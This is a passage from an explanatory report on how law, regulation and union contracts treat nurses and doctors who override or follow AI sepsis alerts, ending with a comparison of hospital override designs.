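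A trial could instead count delayed and needless treatments, which the two rules would affect much more. In the same example, the mandate produced 850 needless treatments and discretion 340, a difference that would show up within weeks on a busy ward. The trial could also detect the delays with a few thousand alerts. The researchers would have to look equally hard for infections under both rules, because a ward that orders fewer tests would otherwise seem to miss fewer cases. They would also need reviewers who didn't know which rule applied, and a record of whether each clinician disputed the prediction or the action.

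## What the law says about overriding and blame

No trial has compared different override rules on hospital wards, but courts, licensing boards and legislatures still have to decide who is responsible when a patient is harmed after an alert. Most of the law they apply is older than the software. It sets out clinicians' duties to patients in some detail but gives clinicians much less legal support for refusing an employer's instructions.

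### Duties that come with a licence

In a negligence suit, the court compares a clinician's conduct with the standard of care, meaning the care it expects of a competent clinician. A hospital's protocol is evidence of that standard but doesn't settle it. The Illinois Supreme Court took this approach in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), which concerned a patient who lost part of a leg after hospital staff failed to act on poor circulation under his cast. The jury could consider the hospital's own rules, but those rules did not conclusively determine what the hospital owed him. By the same reasoning, whether a nurse followed or overrode a sepsis protocol doesn't by itself determine whether she was negligent.

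The court in *Darling* also said that competent nurses would have told the attending doctor about the leg and, if he did nothing, gone to the hospital authorities.

An instruction from above is a poor defence before a licensing board. In *Lunsford v. Board of Nurse Examiners* (1983), a man with chest pain came to a small Texas hospital, and a busy doctor told the nurse to send him to a hospital in another town. She did so without assessing him properly, and he died on the way. The state board suspended her licence for a year. A Texas appeals court upheld the suspension because neither a doctor's order nor hospital policy could remove her own duty to the patient. (Texas also has a "safe harbour" procedure for nurses who think an assignment would breach that duty.)

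California's nursing regulations require nurses to advocate for their patients, including by trying to change decisions that go against the patients' interests. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that, for nurses, warning a doctor or the hospital about such a decision is "quite literally in their scope of practice" (*AB 2575: Rage against the machine*, 2026).

A nurse who thinks an infusion is dangerous must speak up, but that duty doesn't give her the power to change the order, which remains the doctor's decision. If the doctor confirms it, the nurse can refuse to give the infusion herself, but she depends on her employer, a board or a court agreeing with her afterwards.

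California law bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, and it presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 120 days of the complaint. A nurse who reports that a protocol is unsafe is therefore better protected than one who only clicks "disregard protocol". It's unclear whether a court would treat a reason typed into an alert window as a complaint, and many of these windows have no field for entering a reason.

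### Who has to approve a protocol

Hospitals that take Medicare patients must meet federal conditions, one of which (42 CFR 482.24) covers standing orders, order sets and protocols. The hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must review and approve these before use, then regularly review whether they are still useful and safe. The hospital must be able to show that they are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. A practitioner responsible for the patient must promptly sign the resulting order in the record.

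A manager therefore can't lawfully write a sepsis protocol alone, but the bedside nurse has no vote on it. The rule doesn't mention AI alerts, so it's unclear who must approve a change to the software. If analysts lower the threshold for "high risk" from 10 to 8, more patients qualify for a lactate test under the standing order, even though the order itself hasn't changed. Under Medicare's guidance for inspectors, a protocol should identify the criteria for starting an order, so a careful hospital would send the new threshold back to the same leaders.

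The requirement about guidelines leaves a similar gap. Sepsis treatment guidelines, and most of the trials behind them, concern patients whose sepsis a clinician has already recognised. They are good authority for giving such a patient antibiotics, but much weaker authority for treating everyone a model flags, since most of those people don't have sepsis.

The guidance also forbids hospitals from using standing orders in a way that requires staff to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. That could help a nurse whose hospital expects her to decide alone whether a patient is infected. But inspectors enforce these conditions against the hospital, and the rule gives the nurse no claim if the hospital disciplines her.

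### Doctors who comply and hospitals that interfere

The case lawyers cite most often on this question, *Wickline v. State* (1986), concerned payment for a hospital stay. Lois Wickline had surgery on a blocked artery in 1977, and her surgeon asked Medi-Cal, California's health programme for people with low incomes, to pay for eight more days in hospital. Its reviewer approved four, and her doctors sent her home after those four days without asking for more. She developed complications and lost her leg. A jury found against the state, but the Court of Appeal reversed and placed the responsibility on the doctors. It said that a physician who "complies without protest" with a payer's limits, against his own medical judgement, remains responsible for the patient.

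*Wickline* applies fairly directly to a mandate. If a doctor believes that two litres of fluid will harm a dialysis patient but orders them because the hospital tracks compliance, she could not expect the compliance target to excuse her. Under *Wickline*, she would be expected to protest as well as have private doubts, so she should record her objection and take it to someone with authority.

The case has weaknesses as a precedent. Wickline had not sued her doctors, so the court's remark about them wasn't necessary to its decision. Another California appeals court, in *Wilson v. Blue Cross* (1990), thought *Wickline*'s language too broad and allowed a suit against an insurer to proceed. The state legislature later added a protection that *Wickline* lacked. Its statute, which mentions the case by name, protects doctors from retaliation when they protest a policy that they reasonably believe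 impairs their ability to provide appropriate care. The statute covers only physicians, so nurses have to rely on the more general law about complaints.

In *Muse v. Charter Hospital* (1995), the North Carolina Court of Appeals held that a hospital has a duty not to adopt policies that interfere with a doctor's medical judgement. Joe Muse, aged 16, entered the psychiatric hospital in 1986 with depression and suicidal thoughts. The hospital discharged him when his insurance ran out, and he died of an overdose within weeks. His parents argued that the hospital had a policy of discharging patients when their insurance ran out, whatever the doctor thought.

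*Muse* resembles an AI mandate more closely than *Wickline* does because the hospital made the rule. But a sepsis score bears on whether a patient needs antibiotics, whereas the end of an insurance policy tells a doctor nothing about whether a boy is still suicidal. A hospital could also reply that its own doctors had approved the protocol, as federal rules require. A plaintiff would have a better case against a hard stop that left no way to record an exception than against an alert with a "disregard" button. The two decisions are compatible, so a jury could find both that the hospital wrongly imposed the infusion and that the doctor wrongly gave in.

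The American Medical Association's policy on AI offers a simpler principle, that whoever mandates the use of a system should bear all the applicable liability if the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk or averting the harm. The policy doesn't bind courts, and it would shift liability away from the association's own members, but it does place responsibility on whoever has control. However, it applies only if the mandate "prevents" others from acting. UC Davis, for example, says that its blood-draw rule was not a mandate and that Melissa Beebe could have avoided the test with a phone call. Under this principle, a hospital could keep pressuring clinicians to follow a rule and escape liability by describing the rule as advice.

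### California's duty to preserve judgement

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979, which places a duty on the facility, and vetoed Assembly Bill 2575, which would have protected the individual worker. The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills, AB 2575 jointly with the state's labour federation.

California's AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Sheppard's summary, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise independent professional judgement when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

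Legislators weakened the first of these duties as the bill advanced. The bill would at first have banned using AI to replace the judgement of licensed professionals. In April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed the ban to a requirement that facilities ensure no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output. By July legislators had removed that requirement too, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The earlier text had also required a professional to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on AI. The July text required only reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to do so.

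The April wording could have caused trouble for a protocol that has a nurse draw blood as soon as an alert appears, since the score may have been the only reason for the draw. Under the final law, a hospital can point to the button that lets nurses decline the order, even if few press it because a dashboard counts the presses. It is now up to regulators and courts to decide whether a hard stop or a threat of discipline takes away the "ability" to exercise judgement.

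The hospital association and Kaiser Permanente opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, and Epic opposed it outright. Opponents said it was too rigid and did not distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one. Their criticism had some merit for the early drafts, which protected "professional judgement" without defining it, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences observed.

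Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, cited Jabbour's experiment with biased models and sensibly concluded that a human in the loop does not solve every problem. But her bill still relies on that human, and the experiment would support a duty to test the software at least as strongly as a duty to leave clinicians free to override it. A companion law, SB 503, partly creates a duty to test. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that developers and hospitals will have to look for biased effects in these systems and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

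AB 1979 may also cover less than nurses would like. It applies to AI systems, which California law defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Epic's model probably qualifies because it learned its weights from patient data. An alert based on a fixed rule probably doesn't, although it can put just as much pressure on the nurse.

Enforcement is limited. Under the July draft, hospitals that violated the law would have faced the penalties in the state's facility licensing law. According to Sheppard, under the final version medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, and licensing boards can seek injunctions against unlicensed practice. Sheppard mentions no specific penalty for hospitals, and neither law firm describes a claim that nurses could bring themselves.

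### The vetoed bill on retaliation

Assemblymember Liz Ortega wrote AB 2575 after hearing from nurses that their managers expected them to follow the software. She told Capitol Weekly that this put them in a "double bind" because they could either follow a wrong output and take the blame, or override it and risk retaliation. Older law supports her point about blame, since *Wickline* and *Lunsford* both held clinicians responsible for harm that followed from obeying. The evidence of retaliation is thinner and consists mostly of nurses' accounts, several of which their employers dispute.

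The bill changed a great deal between April and September, as successive texts and an April analysis from the California Assembly show:

| Provision | 9 April | 23 April | 18 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to staff that they may override | Yes | Yes, where the standard of care or the law requires an override | No | No |
| Ban on technology that replaces or limits a worker's judgement | Yes | No | No | No |
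| What an employer may not punish | An override the worker thought appropriate, or compliance with approved technology | An override or reliance, if it is the sole reason | The same | The same, with a longer list of duties that still apply |
| Bar on calling a failure to override a superseding cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more exceptions |

Three months before the veto, the June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) replaced the notice of a right to override with information that staff could request, including an inventory of the hospital's decision support systems. The final text dropped those provisions too. The notice might have been the most useful part for a nurse in Beebe's position. Beebe and her hospital gave different accounts of the hospital's rule, and a written statement would have told her which was correct.

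In April, legislators also removed a declaration that employers shouldn't penalise workers who rely in good faith on technology the employer has approved. The final text still treated overriding the technology and relying on it alike, so a hospital couldn't punish a nurse solely for rejecting a correct alert or solely for following a wrong one.

Hospitals feared that the bill would shield harmful overrides. A broad coalition argued in a letter to senators on 18 August, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), that workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override without review or supervision. It also argued that hospitals would risk liability if they responded to a clinician's error with peer review or discipline. The association repeated the claim in its *Bill Tracker* note on the veto, stating that hospitals could not have acted against a worker "even when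 a patient is harmed". Ortega responded to such criticism by saying that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

The text supports Ortega on this point. The June version preserved a worker's duty to meet the standard of care and stay within her scope of practice. The California Assembly's final version added other duties, including following the employer's written policies and the medical staff's rules, but it excluded any policy that requires a worker to accept, defer to or refrain from overriding the software. Without that exclusion, a hospital could have written "follow the alert" into its procedures and punished nurses for breaking them.

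The exclusion also creates a problem because the bill protected an override of the system's output, and a treatment protocol is often a separate document. A nurse who disputes the prediction is plainly overriding the output, but one who accepts it and refuses to give the fluids may not be. The bill would have covered her if the screen itself recommended fluids. But if the screen showed only a risk score, and a hospital policy prescribed fluids for anyone above 20, she arguably broke an ordinary written policy. Adam Hart, who disputed the treatment, might therefore have had less protection than Beebe, who disputed the prediction, although Hart's patient was in greater danger.

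The California Medical Association, which lobbies for physicians, sided with the hospitals in opposing the bill, even though the national association's principle on mandates supports a similar approach. The coalition objected partly to the paperwork, saying that the disclosure rules would cover simple medication warnings and older scoring tools as well as new AI models.

Cost estimates were high for the same reason. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) reports that the University of California expected to spend about $30 million a year, mostly on getting technical details from vendors about every system it used. The state health department put its own costs at $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, according to Capitol Weekly's account of a 31 July Senate report. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of the final bill, which no longer contained the disclosure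 duties. The Labor Commissioner's costs would have remained, at least in part, because that office was to handle complaints of retaliation. Its estimate rose from just over $300,000 a year in the spring to between $3 million and $7 million in the summer, when the bill still contained some disclosure duties.

### What "solely" would have covered

The April amendments barred retaliation "based solely on" an override or on reliance, and the legislature kept that phrase in the final text. A hypothetical case shows its effect. A nurse dismisses a sepsis alert at 2 a.m. because she thinks the patient's fast pulse comes from pain. By 8 a.m. he is in septic shock, and the hospital suspends her.

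Suppose first that the nurse checked the patient every hour, recorded what she found and called the doctor when he got worse, and that the suspension letter cites only her failure to follow the alert. The bill would probably have protected her, because a policy of deferring to the software didn't count as a duty and the hospital gave no other reason. The hospital could argue that the harm to the patient was a second reason. The bill doesn't address that argument, but if it succeeded, nurses would lose protection in the cases where they are most likely to face discipline.

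Suppose that she took no vital signs between two and six, although hospital policy required them every hour. The hospital can suspend her for that. The override is not the only ground for punishing her, so the association's fear of an employee who cannot be disciplined is misplaced here.

The difficult case falls between these. The nurse made the checks, but the hospital alleges that dismissing the alert on this evidence fell below the standard of care, which she denies. Under the California Assembly's final text, the Labor Commissioner could consider the allegation as an alternative reason for the suspension but did not have to decide whether it was true. If the allegation alone is enough, any hospital can defeat a complaint by including one in its letter. But if the Commissioner has to check whether the allegation is sincere, a labour agency official must judge whether pain was a reasonable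 explanation for that pulse.

Newsom vetoed the bill for similar reasons. According to Holland & Knight, he wrote that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them. His objection about expertise has some merit, although the drafters had tried to limit the damage by ensuring that the Commissioner's findings would not bind a malpractice court or a licensing board.

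A future bill could borrow the test in California's general whistleblower law. Under that test, a worker must show that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even if she had not made the report. This would help the nurse in the difficult case, because the hospital would have to back up its allegation with evidence. It would also make hospitals more worried about disciplining anyone who had overridden an alert, and somebody would still have to judge the clinical evidence.

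The legislature had passed AB 2575, with a final Assembly vote of 51 to 16. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed for. Both vetoed bills concerned health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the labour federation, said there was still work to do on human oversight in health care.

SB 947, one of the bills Newsom signed, may help nurses who face discipline over a software score. From 1 July 2027, it will bar all employers from using software output alone to justify discipline or dismissal. A person will have to corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. This could matter to Kaiser advice nurses such as Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls and told Johnson that software for scoring her empathy had trouble with her hoarse voice. The law would do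 less for a nurse who ignored a sepsis alert, because a manager could corroborate a compliance dashboard by finding the override in the chart, whether or not the nurse was right to ignore the alert.

### Blaming the person who did not override

AB 2575's other main clause concerned lawsuits by patients. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal connection between a defendant's fault and the injury, so the defendant is no longer liable. Suppose a faulty model gives a patient with sepsis a very low risk score, a nurse relies on it, and the patient dies. The software company might admit that the model was defective but argue that the nurse's failure to notice the error and override the score was a superseding cause of the death. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from making this argument.

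The bar would not have made clinicians immune. Defendants could still have presented evidence about causation and foreseeability and asked the jury to divide the fault. If damages came to $1 million, a jury might assign 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the nurse. A successful superseding-cause defence would instead reduce the vendor's share to zero. The final text also let defendants show that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as giving clear warnings about the system's limits. It excluded malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians, so they could still have raised the superseding-cause defence.

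This clause mattered more to software companies than to hospitals. A hospital generally has to pay for the negligence of nurses it employs, so it gains little by blaming them. It has more to gain by blaming an independent doctor, and California has many because state law prevents most hospitals from employing physicians.

The defence may also be weaker than its critics assumed. Courts generally don't treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if the defendant should have foreseen it. Clinicians missed planted errors in several experiments, so a vendor would struggle to argue that such a mistake was unforeseeable. Barring the defence might have changed few verdicts, but it would have stopped companies from using it to press for a cheaper settlement.

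California already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Since the veto, a company in the state can still try to blame the person who trusted the system. The vetoed bill would have barred this only when the person had failed to override the system, so it would not have helped a nurse who rejected a correct alert. The mock-juror studies suggest that clinicians are most at risk of blame when they reject correct advice.

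### Proposals elsewhere, and discriminatory tools

California's nurses had sought a right to override before. AB 858, introduced in 2021, would have let hospital staff override health information technology and clinical guidelines when their professional judgement called for it, but it did not become law. In Congress, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts has proposed a Right to Override Act for clinicians who disagree with AI, but it has not passed either.

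Other states have focused on human review of AI output. A Georgia bill, HB 887, would have prohibited health care decisions based solely on AI and required review by a person with authority to override it, but the bill failed. Texas enacted a law in 2025 that permits practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence and review the records it creates. The law obliges practitioners to check the software but does not oblige their employers to accept the result, which is close to the bind that Ortega described.

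Federal civil rights law may occasionally require an override. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits most health care organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include fixed scores as well as AI. Since May 2025 these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider rule as they applied to gender identity, but left the duties concerning race, age and disability in place.

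If a hospital knows that its sepsis model underrates the risk for Black patients, a protocol that withholds attention from anyone with a low score could break this rule. A clinician who overrides the score for such a patient would be helping the hospital comply. Early versions of AB 2575 explicitly included overrides that were necessary to comply with civil rights law. The federal rule does not protect clinicians from discipline. It also would not help a patient like Hart's, who was endangered by a treatment that did not account for her failing kidneys, unless her lawyers could show that the protocol discriminated against her because of a disability.

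### The European Union's oversight rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer to stating a right to override, at least for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output. A screen like UCLA's, with no option to reply "this patient does not have sepsis", would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 if it relied on a high-risk model.

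Article 26 applies to organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Employers must also inform workers' representatives before putting a high-risk system into use in the workplace. The authority requirement could help a clinician who wants to override, but the hospital chooses who oversees the system. It could choose a senior doctor and still expect the bedside nurse to follow the alert until that doctor intervenes. Neither article addresses discipline for an override, which remains subject to each country's employment law.

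The Act generally treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and it separately lists systems that triage patients in emergency care. A sepsis model would probably fall into the first group. Under the original timetable, the duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month, and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

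## Union contracts, hospital procedures and proposed rules

A union contract can limit an employer's power to discipline staff where the law does not. American nurses' unions have negotiated clauses on AI at many hospitals since 2024. These clauses can require a hospital to give notice of new software or consult staff about it. They can also give nurses the right to override an alert or protect them from discipline for doing so. Many contracts also let the union take a dispute to arbitration, where an outsider accepted by both sides makes a binding decision.

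### What the contracts provide

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract on 26 October 2026, eleven days after voting overwhelmingly to authorise a strike. The contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026). In the statement Goldstein quotes, the hospital's owner mentioned pay and benefits but not AI.

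A promise to protect clinical judgement could mean that a nurse may decline a blood test on her own authority, or only that software must not replace her. If the hospital disciplined a nurse for an override, an arbitrator would have to choose between those readings, relying heavily on the exact wording.

The New York contracts followed a strike that began in January 2026. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West settled first, and the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) announced ratification on 11 February (*Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West*, 2026). Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a proposed settlement and stayed on strike until a new tentative deal on 20 February, which also included AI safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. NYSNA's list of gains describes the safeguards in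 one line, as the first in these hospitals' contracts. An earlier agreement at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital is easier to interpret, because Pat Kane, the union's executive director, wrote that nurses there review AI before the hospital introduces it.

Kaiser Permanente has held separate talks with different unions. On 22 August 2025, its negotiators agreed the text of *AI and Technology* (2025) with those of the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser workers, including some registered nurses in California. Under this text, AI should complement clinical judgement, with human evaluation and "the ability to intervene, as appropriate". Kaiser must tell the union about any new AI that will monitor productivity or performance. A task force of five union and five management members discusses technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets,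 and it can make recommendations.

The text does not plainly grant a right to override, and it offers no protection from discipline. A nurse could cite "the ability to intervene" in her defence, but Kaiser could reply that she could have intervened by calling a doctor. A drafting note shows that negotiators moved the words "hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action" from the commitments on ethical use to the topics that the task force may discuss. Disputes about notice of monitoring tools are handled only under the local contracts, not through the national agreement's procedure. A change to the sepsis threshold at one hospital would normally be too local for the task force.

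Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed Kaiser's talks with its unions, in which a special subgroup spent more than 150 hours on AI, and described them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. The unions wanted a say from the moment someone defined the problem the software was supposed to solve. Managers doubted this was feasible, because Kaiser makes technology decisions in many places and some are confidential. They also wanted to move quickly. The report is enthusiastic about the outcome, but Kochan had a stake in it because he had presented the framework for worker involvement to both sides before bargaining began.

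Kaiser stopped bargaining in mid-December 2025, and up to 31,000 workers in California and Hawaii went on strike from 26 January to 24 February, according to Los Angeles Times' *Major Kaiser Permanente strike in California to end after ‘significant movement’* (2026). Maui Now's *Kaiser Permanente reports Alliance Unions ratify new contracts to deliver wage increases* (2026) reports that Kaiser moved the unresolved topics to local talks and workers eventually ratified 52 contracts. One of the unions lists new language on AI among its gains, according to Random Lengths News' *UFCW Southern California Kaiser Permanente Workers Ratify New Contract* (2026). It isn't certain that all 52 contracts include the August text unchanged, but Kochan and colleagues treat it as in force, and MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that Kaiser is upgrading its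 project tracker, one of the steps in that text.

Other registered nurses at Kaiser in California belong to the California Nurses Association, which is not part of the Alliance. They planned pickets for 1 September 2026 over short staffing and protections around AI in patient care (Vinasco, 2026, *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*). They were still bargaining on 9 September, when *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* (Twenter, 2026) described the advice-line nurses' complaints.

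Two other agreements cover hospitals that use the kind of software in dispute. The University of California, which employs Melissa Beebe, reached a tentative agreement in November 2025 covering more than 25,000 nurses. According to the California Nurses Association's summary, *Tentative Agreement Reached*, nurses will have "a central role in selecting, designing, and validating new technology", including AI. At Munson Healthcare, where the sepsis alert automatically orders blood tests, the nurses' union announced in June 2026 a tentative contract with "guardrails" around AI, according to Interlochen Public Radio (2026).

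National Nurses United has described its contract gains on AI both as a veto and as a say in decisions, which is much weaker. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports the union's claim that Mission Hospital in North Carolina, part of the HCA hospital chain, may not use AI without the union's approval. Mission did not respond to Healthcare Brew's request for comment. When nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified contracts in 2024, the union said only that they would "have a say" in introducing technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*.

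The table sets out what each agreement gives a nurse. "No detail" means that the public descriptions above don't cover the point.

| Agreement | Notice | Consultation | Right to override | Protection from discipline | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny General, 2026 | No detail | No detail | Protects "clinical judgment"; no detail | No detail | No detail |
| New York City hospitals, 2026 | No detail | No detail | No detail | No detail | No detail |
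| Kaiser and the Alliance, August 2025 text | Yes, for tools that monitor staff | Yes, through a task force that makes recommendations | No clear right | No; the task force may discuss discipline | Monitoring disputes follow local contracts |
| University of California, 2025 | No detail | Yes, on selection, design and validation | No detail | General just-cause rule | General process, which the union says is stronger |
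| Mission Hospital, 2024 | No detail | Union approval, according to the union | No detail | No detail | No detail |

Older contract provisions may help a nurse more than a new AI clause. Most union contracts allow discipline only for just cause, and the University of California's contract now extends that protection to all per diem nurses. In arbitration, the employer normally has to prove that the nurse broke a reasonable rule she knew about and that the punishment was proportionate. A hospital that describes its sepsis protocol as advice would struggle to prove that a nurse broke a rule by declining to do a blood test.

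Refusing to give a treatment is riskier. Arbitrators generally expect employees to obey an instruction first and later file a grievance (a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract). They make exceptions where obeying would be dangerous or unlawful, so a nurse in Adam Hart's position would need good reason to think the infusion would harm the patient.

### Testing a clause at Montefiore

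The first public dispute over the New York safeguards came in July 2026, when Montefiore laid off 12 nurses who reviewed records to show insurers that patients' care was necessary. The nurses had begun using software from a company called Datavant after the strike. Thubron, in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, quotes a member of the union's executive committee who called the layoffs a violation of the new contract.

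Montefiore called the union's claims inaccurate and described the software as a nonclinical program for paperwork. It did not say whether the program uses AI, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), although Datavant calls its product an AI platform on its website. The two sides also disagree about whether the 45 days' warning the nurses received was proper notice. Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses, said it was not.

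Before anyone can decide whether Montefiore broke a promise, they have to settle whether the software is AI and whether the work is clinical. An override dispute could raise similar questions. A hospital could argue that a sepsis alert based on a fixed rule isn't AI, or that a clause about AI doesn't cover the protocol attached to the alert. Unions could avoid both arguments with a clause covering any software that recommends or triggers care, along with any protocol attached to it.

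### Routes during a shift and after it

A union contract rarely helps while a patient is waiting for treatment. The first deadline in the sepsis bundle comes after three hours, and a patient in shock needs treatment much sooner. A nurse who disagrees with an alert therefore depends on the chain of command. She calls the responsible doctor and, if that fails, goes through the charge nurse to the nursing supervisor, a more senior doctor and finally the administrator on call. TeamSTEPPS, a federal training programme for hospital teams, teaches staff to state a safety concern at least twice and then escalate it if nobody responds. Most hospitals also have a rapid-response team that a nurse can call if the patient is deteriorating.

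This can take minutes, but it works poorly when everyone in the chain wants the protocol followed, as Hart's charge nurse did. A policy that let Hart go straight to a doctor would have been more useful than one that sent him through each rank.

Unions provide a form, often called an assignment despite objection, for nurses to protest unsafe assignments in writing. The nurse tells a supervisor that the assignment is unsafe, records the reason and keeps working under protest. The form was developed mainly for short staffing. It creates evidence that she gave warning, but she still accepts the assignment, so it does not help if she believes the next step will injure the patient.

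Texas has a stronger procedure. A nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment or order would breach her duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbour" before carrying it out. A brief written request is enough at first, and she adds the details before leaving work. A peer review committee of nurses then normally has 14 days to decide whether she was right, though doctors decide whether a doctor's order was medically reasonable. Meanwhile, the employer may not retaliate against her, and carrying out a disputed assignment generally doesn't put her licence at risk.

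Safe harbour protects a nurse within minutes, but the ruling comes two weeks later, too late to settle whether she should start an infusion that night. In an emergency, she also has to write the request while the patient needs her. A hospital that wanted the procedure to work for sepsis could build the request into the alert.

The remaining routes are slower. An incident report goes to the quality or safety department, which may find a pattern across many patients. A joint practice committee, made up of nurses and sometimes managers, can ask for a change to the protocol. The University of California's new agreement lengthens the union's professional practice committee meetings from three hours to four and adds seats for nurses. A grievance can overturn a suspension, but arbitration often takes months.

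| Route | What it can settle | Usual time | Fast enough for a sepsis alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or chain of command | The patient's treatment | Minutes, sometimes an hour | Yes, if someone with authority answers |
| Written objection to an assignment | Whether the nurse gave warning | Minutes to write, weeks to review | No |
| Texas safe harbour | The nurse's protection, then who was right | Immediate protection, about two weeks for a ruling | For protection only |
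| Incident report | Whether a problem recurs | Days or weeks | No |
| Joint practice committee | The wording of the protocol | A month or more | No |
| Grievance and arbitration | Discipline and breaches of contract | Months | No |

A nurse can protect her current patient only by talking to someone who can change the order. The slower routes can still protect later patients, as long as she has recorded what she disputed.

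### Five ways to handle an override

A hospital can choose how hard it is to override an alert. Beebe disputed the prediction for a leukaemia patient, and the required step was a blood test, while Hart disputed giving fluids to a dialysis patient.

If the hospital allows no overrides, Beebe draws the blood and Hart starts the infusion. Beebe's patient loses little, since this is roughly what happened anyway, but Hart's patient might end up with fluid in her lungs. Nobody waits for permission and every case the alert catches gets treated, but every false alert leads to a needless step. The hospital is the obvious party to blame for injuries, although a court or licensing board could still hold the nurse to her own duty.

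Requiring a doctor's approval suits Hart's case better than Beebe's. Hart's patient had dangerously low blood pressure, so if he withheld the fluids, she needed another treatment that only a prescriber could order. Beebe's dispute could have ended with no test and no other treatment. Calling a doctor may take longer than drawing the blood, so a busy nurse in her position has a reason to do a test she thinks is pointless. The approving doctor takes on much of the blame for a mistake, which may be a relief to the nurse. But a doctor who doesn't answer can delay treatment, a danger that the trial of a near-hard stop on drug orders demonstrated.

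Another possible rule would let a nurse override the protocol if she records a reason. Beebe could write that the patient has leukaemia and that she sees no other sign of infection. Nobody else would have to stop work, and the informatics team could later count how often nurses give leukaemia as a reason. Beebe should have to check the patient again within an hour, because a missed infection would be especially dangerous for him. In Hart's case, recording a reason would stop the infusion but leave the patient without treatment until a doctor came. If either nurse's decision turned out to be wrong, the nurse's name would be recorded beside it.

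UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, sends its AI alerts to a second clinician rather than straight to the bedside. The Colorado Sun reported in 2023 that a three-month pilot of the alerts had not helped staff find more sepsis or find it earlier. When managers asked why, doctors and nurses said they were fully occupied with patients who were already sick. Some nurses were so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and entered them at the end of the shift, which set off a burst of late alerts. UCHealth kept the software's sensitivity the same but redirected its alerts to intensive care nurses in an office building in Aurora.

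Each remote nurse monitors data from up to 500 patients. When an alert appears, the nurse can read the chart, look into the room through a camera and decide whether to contact the bedside team or call out a specialist team. UCHealth says staff now identify sepsis more than two hours earlier and estimates that the system saves 375 lives a year.

The estimate of 375 lives saved a year needs caution. In New York's records, each hour of delay in completing the first steps of treatment was associated with 4% higher odds of death. If that relationship is causal and one patient in five would otherwise die, treating everyone two hours sooner would save about 12 lives per 1,000 patients. At that rate, UCHealth would need about 30,000 sepsis patients a year to save 375. Its chief virtual nursing officer uses a higher figure, a 10% rise in mortality for each hour, which would reduce the number of patients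 needed to about 11,000. The redesign after the failed pilot is more persuasive than the estimate of lives saved, because it answered a specific complaint from staff.

In Beebe's case, a remote nurse might have read about the patient's leukaemia and dismissed the alert, or might have ordered the test because she knew less than Beebe about cancer patients. Hart's flag appeared while the ambulance crew was still giving its report, so a remote nurse would have had little to read and could easily have missed the catheter. Both nurses may be blamed, and the final decision becomes harder to dispute because the bedside nurse now disagrees with a person as well as a score.

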